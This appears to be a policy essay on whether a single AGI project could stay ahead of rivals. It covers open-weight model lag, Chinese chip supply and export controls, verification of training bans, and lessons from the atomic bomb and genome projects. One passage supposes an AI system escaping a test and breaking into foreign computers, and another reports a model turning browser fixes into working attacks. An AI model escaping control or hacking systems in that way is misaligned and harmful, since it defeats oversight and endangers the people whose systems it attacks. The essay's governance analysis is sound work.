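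Open-weight developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. However far they are behind the project, so is everybody else, including terrorists.

Stealing the project's model weights helps a thief most while the project is paused. Stolen weights soon go out of date if the project keeps improving its models, but during a pause the thief has a model as good as any in the world. The thief would still need chips to run many copies or train a successor.

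### How far behind they are today

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing them with the best American models shows roughly how far behind both China and the open-weight developers are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such comparisons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of hacking skill. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

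| What was compared | Published | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 overall (CAISI) | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 on hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

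By July, the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured for models released through most of 2025. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has fewer long attacks. One long attack is a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with a February model on this attack until the eleventh step, then stalled.

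The true gaps may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a measured lag of four months would really be closer to eight. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

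In the earlier example, building a safe system took five months longer than building an unsafe one. A merged project with a seven-month lead could build the safe one and still finish two months ahead, but with a four-month lead it would finish a month behind.

Rivals may be catching up partly by copying. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without permission. This method, called distillation, passes on some of a model's ability without theft of its weights. Graphistry hasn't proved the claim, and Z.ai did not respond to it. If it is true, a project could slow its rivals by refusing to sell access to its best models, but it would give up the revenue and most of the public benefit.

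A holdout can do harm even if it stays behind. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A lead gives the project time for safety work, but it doesn't protect anyone from the models that holdouts already have.

### Computing power by country

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap between models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and their share had been falling.

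China's own factories are unlikely to change this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei mainly lacks high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and will probably use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three or four years until at least 2030.

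Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. Epoch AI combines evidence on how chips leave legal supply chains with evidence on how brokers sell them inside China. Its middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

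### Export controls in November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip, and officials began considering applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers, and the chips faced a 25 per cent tariff on their way through the United States.

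The arrangement lasted less than a year. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. Another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. Their combined computing power is about two thirds that of the chips Huawei will produce this year, so letting them in would be a quick way to speed up Chinese AI. Beijing apparently cares more about building up its own chip industry, which is further evidence against a Chinese crash programme.

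Chinese companies had also been renting advanced chips in other countries. The day before Nvidia's announcement, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop this, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, citing TechCrunch, reports that large foreign data centres that want Nvidia chips must now certify that they don't serve Chinese customers. The president of the Chinese company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

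The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At last quarter's rate, direct sales to China would have come to about $10 billion a year. If Jefferies is even roughly right, renting chips abroad was a much bigger route than buying them legally. Nvidia expects no effect on its revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips.

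A president can also reverse the controls, as Trump did with the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A single project would need the controls to last as long as it planned to go slowly, perhaps through several elections.

### How long a monopoly on computing power lasts

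Better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Suppose that the number needed falls by a factor *k* each year, and that an outsider has one hundredth of the project's computing power. After *t* years, the outsider's chips go *k*ᵗ times as far. It therefore reaches the project's present level when *k*ᵗ = 100, which gives

*t* = ln 100 ÷ ln *k*.

| *k* | Calculations needed halve every | Outsider with one hundredth | Outsider with one tenth |
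|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 3 months | 1.7 years | 10 months |

The project could pause for these lengths of time before the outsider caught up. Even at the slowest rate, the outsider would reach the start of Gan's dangerous period after about 50 months, when the careful project would still have 19 months to go.

The rate of 3 comes from Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of a halving about every eight months. The estimate's range was 5 to 14 months, which puts *k* between 1.8 and 5.3 and the outsider's delay between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about 4. A rate of 6 is slightly above Epoch AI's range. The rate of 16 illustrates what might happen if AI systems took over much of the research, and it is far less certain than 3 or 6.

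The formula overestimates China's current lag behind America, a measured four to seven months. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, which at *k* = 3 should put it 22 months behind. If China's stock of chips also tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, the predicted gap would still be 11 months.

Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers rent chips abroad and may copy American models, and the tests may overstate how good their models are. National totals are also a poor guide to how much computing power any one developer uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that companies other than the top AI developers use much of the world's AI computing power. Whatever the combination of causes, the times in the table are too long for an outsider that can read other people's research, rent their chips and copy their products.

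An outsider may take longer to catch up if it can't use the project's methods. At present, small developers benefit from methods that larger ones discovered and published. If a single project employed most of the best researchers and kept their work secret, outsiders would have to make the discoveries themselves, with fewer chips for experiments. Suppose *k*, the factor by which better methods reduce the computing power needed each year, fell to 2 for them. An outsider with one hundredth of the project's computing power would then need 6.6 years to reach the project's present level, and at 1.5 it would need more than 11. But one researcher who left the project could give an outsider several years' worth of methods at once. Secrecy would also keep safety research from developers outside the project unless the project published that research separately.

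### Would a US merger widen the lead?

Hadshar and Davidson argue in a note for Forethought that merging American developers could lengthen or shorten the country's lead. Pooling chips might lengthen it, but China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do so faster and more efficiently than the United States. China could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

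How far a merged American project would lead China in computing power depends heavily on whether China merges its projects too. If the leading developer in each country has a quarter of that country's AI chips, national shares of computing power give the American leader about seven times as much as the Chinese one. If only the Americans merged, and their project took over all American AI chips, it would have 29 times as much as the leading Chinese developer. If China did the same, the ratio would return to about seven.

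Merging could even narrow the American lead if China's chips are more scattered than America's, because the country with more scattered chips gains more from pooling them. If China's leading developer has only a tenth of the country's chips, the leading American developer starts with 18 times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. Full mergers in both countries would reduce that to seven times as much.

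Chip supply is the strongest reason to expect a wider lead. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that China would speed up, but they said it might lack the computing power to compete. Epoch AI's later estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 make such a shortage more plausible. A blockade of Taiwan would also be expensive for China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. However, merging the American AI companies would not be enough to give the project most of the country's chips, because other companies use so many of them. The government would have to redirect those chips as well.

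Theft could cancel the whole advantage, and a merger would give China more reason to attempt it. With a lead of four to seven months, one successful theft would matter more than several months of faster work.

Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a longer lead might not result in more caution. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, the president might find it harder to order a pause at the critical time, even with more months to spare.

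### How governments could check a ban

A project that relies on a ban must be able to find large training runs outside it. Such a run needs thousands of chips, so governments would start by tracking who buys them and where they go. Smuggling makes this difficult today. Smugglers may have supplied a third of China's computing power despite American efforts to keep advanced chips out of the country. Manufacturers could instead build chips that confirm their own location or refuse to run without permission, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them.

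Large data centres are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, company statements and the size of its cooling equipment. In March 2026 Epoch judged that one building wasn't yet working at full capacity, because no vapour rose from its cooling towers and a crane still stood over it. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch put the site's capacity in August at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. If private researchers can do this mostly from public information, governments with their own satellites can presumably do better.

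Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, which is realistic for training, Horinger could perform MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in a little over four hours. It would need about six months to reach the limit of 10²⁷ in MacAskill's draft treaty. An inspector who visited every month could therefore have a good chance of noticing a run that broke the higher limit, but enforcing the lower one would require constant monitoring. Someone with 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ calculations.

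Constant monitoring is the least developed part. Inspectors would have to confirm what kind of work the chips were doing without learning commercial or military secrets. Barnett and Scher listed this among their open research questions in 2025. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, before agreeing to use it. Finke describes a stronger arrangement in which states could stop work in one another's data centres by withholding keys. But Finke's 2026 analysis assumes that states won't have this ability and would keep to an agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

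Published models can provide evidence too. A study described in The Indian Express found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on banned Nvidia chips. Such patterns could help catch a smuggler after the fact, but they wouldn't reveal a model that its developer kept secret.

Insiders could reveal such a model. A secret programme needs researchers, engineers and people to run its buildings, and any of them might talk if other countries offered protection. But that may take years. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned much of its scale only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A disclosure that slow would come too late to stop a holdout that needed two years to catch up.

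Governments can find very large data centres and follow most of the trade in chips. They can't yet confirm what a rival is using its chips for or be sure of finding small sites. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate, so two governments could read the same evidence differently. For now, a ban with a high limit would be more credible than one with a low limit.

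### Giving holdouts a reason to stop

Since checks will miss some things, a project also needs holdouts to prefer stopping their own AGI work. The alliance and worldwide plans offer them a share of the gains, and governments could add chips, cheap access to models or protection from AI attacks. This could be a very good deal for most countries, because they have no frontier developer to give up.

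A country that can download a free model about as good as the best of four to seven months ago gains little from restricted access to the project's models. The free model may also be cheaper to run. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models could reliably do cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the real cost of running the Chinese model may vary. The project's models would become more attractive if China stopped its developers from publishing new weights and the existing ones fell behind, but that would be very difficult to arrange without China's help.

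China is the hardest country to persuade to join by offering chips. It blocked imports of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that the United States had approved for sale. Chinese leaders might care more about a promise that the United States would not use AI against them, but they would need some way to check that it was keeping that promise.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day. If a system escaped from a test and broke into foreign computers, for example, talks about incidents could stop either side from mistaking the accident for an attack, but they would not by themselves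 limit what anyone builds.

The two governments then argued mostly about chips. Chinese officials warned against further restrictions, the United States issued its rule on foreign data centres anyway, and China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. According to The Vanguard USA, Trump was due to meet Xi again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The rule may strengthen the American position by making chips scarcer in China, but it also gives China more reason to see American safety proposals as part of an effort to hold it back.

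If one capable country stays out, the agreement could break down among the others. Finke suggests that members might be entitled to leave a treaty if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking them. A holdout could end the project's monopoly without reaching AGI first, since members may start racing again when they see it catching up.

### What would settle whether holdouts can be contained

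The November rule is a useful test of whether control of computing power can hold back even a great power. It can if the rule cuts off most of the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad and their models fall further behind over the next two years. If the lag stays at four to seven months despite the cutoff, copying and better methods must matter more than chips. Researchers would have to allow for smuggling and any change in the H200 policy.

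Governments could test the catch-up calculation directly by giving a small team one hundredth of a frontier developer's computing power, limiting it to published research, and measuring how long it takes to match an older frontier model. A second team could also train on the outputs of current models, to show how much distillation helps. This would give a separate catch-up rate for each kind of outsider, whereas present estimates describe the field as a whole.

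Inspectors also need practice against someone trying to deceive them. Two friendly governments could each prepare a large training run without declaring it and see whether, and how quickly, the other found it. If they usually found such runs within weeks, a ban with a high limit could give a project years for safety work. If they often missed them, the project would have to rely on its lead, which is probably less than a year now.

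## What the atomic bomb and the human genome show about single projects

Nobody has yet combined AGI development into a single project, but governments have tried single projects for other technologies. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, then proposed in 1946 that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear work. From 1990, public laboratories in several countries worked together to sequence the human genome. These histories give some evidence about whether a project without a close rival takes more care, and whether outsiders accept its position.

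### The race against Germany

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that this might make a bomb possible and asked other physicists to keep their results secret. A French team published two articles anyway, in March and April 1939. As Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Germany held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second article appeared.

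In August 1939, Leo Szilard wrote a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. But American work on a bomb stayed with a small, badly run committee until British scientists showed that one was practical. The United States then spent $1.8 billion in three years, more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about one American in a thousand.

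General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos. The project spent money to save time. It tried several ways of separating the kind of uranium it needed and developed two types of bomb, because nobody knew which would work. It finished the first bombs of the two types within three days of each other.

### After the German threat disappeared

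British scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). In an early 1944 memo quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Groves agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but wrote that repeated reports of German uranium and research "must be explained away" before the Allies could disregard the threat. That standard was prudent in wartime, but intelligence could hardly ever meet it, because no spy can prove that a secret laboratory doesn't exist.

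Much better evidence came in November 1944, when an American scientific intelligence team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later told the Senate that the Germans were still at an early experimental stage when the war ended. Time reported that their leading physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away".

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat resigned once he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and left before Christmas. Makhijani reports that the Manhattan Project did not let Rotblat discuss his decision with his colleagues.

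Hardly anyone followed him. Los Alamos was in a "race against the clock", according to the CERN Courier, and few people there questioned whether to continue, although they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project detonated its first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

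### What kept the pace up

The war with Japan was the most important reason the work continued, because a weapon that might end it sooner could save Allied soldiers, but there were others. James Byrnes, a senior official who soon became secretary of state, had warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed after costing so much. President Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he bargained with Stalin at Potsdam. According to Rotblat, his colleagues most often said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers.

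The deadline affected how careful the project was. Its chief meteorologist preferred to hold the Trinity test later in the week, because rain could bring radioactive dust down on nearby communities. Groves kept to 16 July, the day before the Potsdam conference opened, and delayed the test by only an hour and a half when a storm arrived. The army had trucks ready for an evacuation but didn't warn the people who lived nearby.

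Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds that the bomb makers' reasons for continuing sound much like those of AI developers today, and concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. The years after the war suggest a less fatalistic reading, because work on the bomb slowed once the war was over and nobody else had one. Many scientists left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1945, and the United States still had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. The work accelerated again after the Soviet test of August 1949. Within six months, Truman had ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead, against the advice of a committee chaired by Oppenheimer.

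This pattern supports the premise that competition makes developers hurry, but it gives much less support to the premise that a project spends the time it gains on safety. The slower pace after 1945 came from demobilisation, and dangerous practices continued. In May 1946, with no enemy to race, the physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold part of a shell away from a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped, the core released a burst of radiation, and Slotin died nine days later. Los Alamos moved such experiments to remote control only after this accident, the second fatal one in nine months.

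### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project took one danger to the whole world seriously. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere.

Physicists tested the idea by comparing the energy that fusing nitrogen would release at each temperature with the energy that hot gas would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gas gained energy faster than it lost it. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible. In a later report dated August 1946, more than a year after Trinity, Teller and two colleagues deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused very easily, and found that the losses still exceeded the gains by a factor of at least 1.6. They also recommended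 further work, because nobody had good measurements of the reactions.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. Either way, a few physicists judged the risk in secret, and nobody outside the project could check their work or object.

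The Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere shows that a secret project can investigate an extreme danger even in wartime. But the calculation took only a few people's time and gave a reassuring answer, so the project never had to choose, as an AGI project might, between a real chance of catastrophe and a long delay.

In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that the more common form of lithium in its fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion. The lithium made the bomb two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. The fallout harmed people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Having no domestic competitor in this work didn't protect the United States from an error its own experts had missed.

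### How the lead was lost

American officials expected their lead to last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites a war plan which assumed that the United States would probably have a monopoly on atomic weapons until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Many American policymakers had been so confident that they opposed building a system to detect such a test. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, were closer when they warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

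Spies shortened the delay. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, passed the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied its design. The United States also gave information away when it published an official account of the project six days after Hiroshima, partly to show what people could safely disclose. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors. Groves cut this from the second edition, so Soviet readers could compare the two and see what he wanted to hide.

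Control of raw materials didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb either. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. But Soviet troops found uranium in Germany that brought their first large reactor forward by about a year. Ord also points out that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control in the long run.

The project also lost Britain as a partner. Britain had paused its own programme and sent its scientists to join the American one, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that the two countries would keep working together after the war. Most members of Congress did not know of the promise, and in August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended the sharing of nuclear secrets. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. For the smaller members of an American-led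 AGI alliance, this is a worse precedent than Intelsat, because Britain had given up its lead in exchange for a partnership whose terms it could not enforce.

### A monopoly under the United Nations

For about a year after Hiroshima, the United States government seriously considered giving up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, published a plan written mainly by Oppenheimer and four other consultants. The plan would have created an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous nuclear work.

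The consultants didn't think inspection alone could work, because an inspector would have to prove that a country's own uranium mine or reactor was secretly serving a weapons programme. If only the Authority could run mines and reactors, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. For much the same reason, Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC proposal would make all large training runs outside one laboratory illegal.

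The Authority would have spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. It would have supplied national power stations with "denatured" fuel, treated so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this treatment was impractical. An AI treaty would be a similar gamble if it relied on chips that could report what they were computing before anyone had shown that such chips worked.

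Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that the world had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal.

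| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does dangerous nuclear work | The Authority, which also owns the mines | The Authority, but private companies may mine and refine uranium | National governments, but not for weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end, with no fixed date | Given up after controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
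| Punishment for violators | None specified | "Immediate, swift, and sure" | Left to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The order of the steps mattered as much as the final arrangement. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium first, while the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both at once. Gromyko's proposed sequence would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

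In the last days of 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, which had a veto in the Security Council, so the vote did not put it into effect.

### Would better terms have saved it?

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Stalin fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, before Baruch made his proposal. He rejected foreign inspectors and thought he could catch up or compensate with a larger army. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

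American support was weak too. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to keep ahead in any arms race. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope in the plan and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The United States and the Soviet Union were also quarrelling about Poland, Germany and Iran.

Inspection was a harder problem, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed which Soviet sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both sides. A government that lets inspectors into its AI data centres today could also worry about revealing targets, although satellites already show where most of the large data centres are.

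Baruch's terms made agreement less likely, but they probably didn't decide the outcome. He spent months arguing about the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe call strategically irrelevant. If a major power had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war without the Security Council's permission, and no vote could have forced the violator to obey. His insistence gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse and left him little room to compromise. The order of the plan's steps was a more serious flaw, though a fairer order would still have required Stalin to accept inspectors.

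Zaidi and Dafoe list changes that might have made a difference, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or if military power had been more equal. The second is encouraging for AI. The United States was four years ahead of the Soviet Union in developing the bomb in 1945, whereas the best Chinese models are four to seven months behind the American ones, so it may be easier to find terms that require both sides to give up about the same amount. Starting talks earlier might also have helped. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks before anyone used it. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded, but by 1946 he had seen what the weapon could do and was already building one.

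Governments eventually settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects national nuclear programmes instead of owning them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. This is a success for a common rule, but it came slowly and didn't disarm the states that were already ahead. A rule that allowed existing AGI projects and stopped only new ones would leave the present race as it is.

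### The genome project and its competitor

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. Its members included public laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts its spending at the equivalent of $400 million a year in 2020 dollars over 13 years. The project had no legal monopoly, and from 1996 its main laboratories published new data within 24 hours.

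In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of laboratory instruments announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. The public project planned to map the DNA first and then sequence it piece by piece. Celera would break the whole genome into tiny fragments, read them with new machines, and use computers to put them in order. It intended to sell access to its data and patent some of the genes.

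The public project changed its timetable within five months, before Celera had sequenced any human DNA. It moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001, then brought the draft's date forward to the spring of 2000. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for a large expansion of its laboratory near Cambridge.

To go faster, the Human Genome Project gave up some completeness. Its laboratories had planned to finish each piece to a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters, but they instead produced a rough draft of the genome first. The draft they published in February 2001 had about 150,000 gaps and lacked about a tenth of the part of the genome that contains most genes. The project also concentrated its work in five large centres, so smaller laboratories lost much of their role.

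The contest ended in an official tie. After a government official arranged a truce, President Clinton announced both drafts at the White House in June 2000, alongside Venter and the public project's leader, Francis Collins. Celera had an advantage throughout because it could use the public data while keeping its own private. But it could not build a lasting business on selling what its competitor gave away. Venter left in 2002, and the company turned to developing drugs. The public project published a nearly complete sequence, with fewer than 400 gaps, in April 2003.

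The public project's hurry therefore did little lasting harm to the science, since researchers could correct the draft later. It may also have kept Celera from controlling far more of the genome for longer. The economist Heidi Williams found that genes Celera sequenced first, and whose data it restricted for a time, later attracted 20 to 30 per cent less research and product development.

If competition led an AGI project to build a rough system first and finish the safety work later, the rough system might do damage that could not be fixed afterwards. The genome case is good evidence that, without a ban on rivals, a public project will speed up when a credible competitor appears. It also suggests that openness is a disadvantage in a race, because anything the careful project publishes can help its rival.

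The Human Genome Project took more care than the bomb makers did. Its American agencies spent 3 to 5 per cent of their genome budgets on studying the ethical, legal and social effects of the research. Lawyers and ethicists studied questions such as whether employers or insurers might discriminate against people because of their genes, and Congress banned much of this discrimination in 2008. The agencies set the money aside from the start, so the researchers didn't have to sacrifice deadlines to fund this work. But the lawyers and ethicists had no power to delay the sequencing, even during the race with Celera.

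### Where AI differs from the bomb

Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Szilard, according to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Foreign Affairs article. Many writers think such comparisons are misleading.

Ownership is the most obvious difference. The American government started and ran the whole bomb project, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, while companies are building AI. In War on the Rocks in September 2026, Rebecca Gibbons compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with an AI chief executive's power to release a model. The president is elected, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the chief executive answers to investors. This difference gives some support to public control of AI, but not necessarily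 to merging developers into a single project, and Gibbons asks for rules that cover every developer.

AI also has far more commercial uses than nuclear weapons, which armies lock away. AI companies earn money by spreading their products as widely as possible, so Gibbons expects AI to be much harder to keep safe and under control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) similarly objects to using the Manhattan Project and CERN as models, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be effectively beyond private companies. Companies now spend far more than that, so a government can no longer assume it will be the only buyer.

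A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Zaidi and Dafoe write that more bombs bring little benefit once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so rivals may find it harder to agree on how much AI capability is enough.

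Nuclear programmes are also easier to spot than AI projects. Other countries can detect a test explosion from far away, but a developer can train and test a dangerous model inside an ordinary data centre. Each bomb needs uranium or plutonium, while anyone can copy a finished AI model at almost no cost.

Supporters of controls reply that advanced chips could be the material to control, as uranium is for nuclear weapons. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because many countries have uranium ore but only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost billions of dollars to build.

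But control of uranium and enrichment preserved the monopoly on the bomb only for some years. The hardest step was separating the rare form of uranium that can explode, which took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States developed centrifuges that could do this, which Ord reports were about 50 times as efficient as other methods. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb. Better training methods similarly reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and probably do so faster. Control of chips could therefore preserve a project's monopoly for years, but not permanently.

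### How much weight the cases can bear

All five major powers in the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb, and only the American project succeeded before the war ended. People who use the American project as a model for AGI are therefore relying on an exception. The other projects mostly lacked money, materials or political support, so their slow progress is not evidence of how cautious they were.

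Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the attempt at international control is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions instead of relying on the outcome. The same advice applies to the other two cases. Three cases are too few to show how often a single project would be careful, but they can disprove the claim that removing a rival is enough to make a project careful, because Groves kept his deadline after he no longer had a German rival.

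None of the three projects was trying to build something that might escape its makers' control, and none had to give up months of progress to prevent that. A closer precedent would be a project that was well ahead, found a serious danger in its own work and stopped until it understood the problem. Biologists came close to this in 1974, when leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely observed the pause until they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. They paused without merging their laboratories, though they had far less money at stake than AI companies do and were not trying to win a war.

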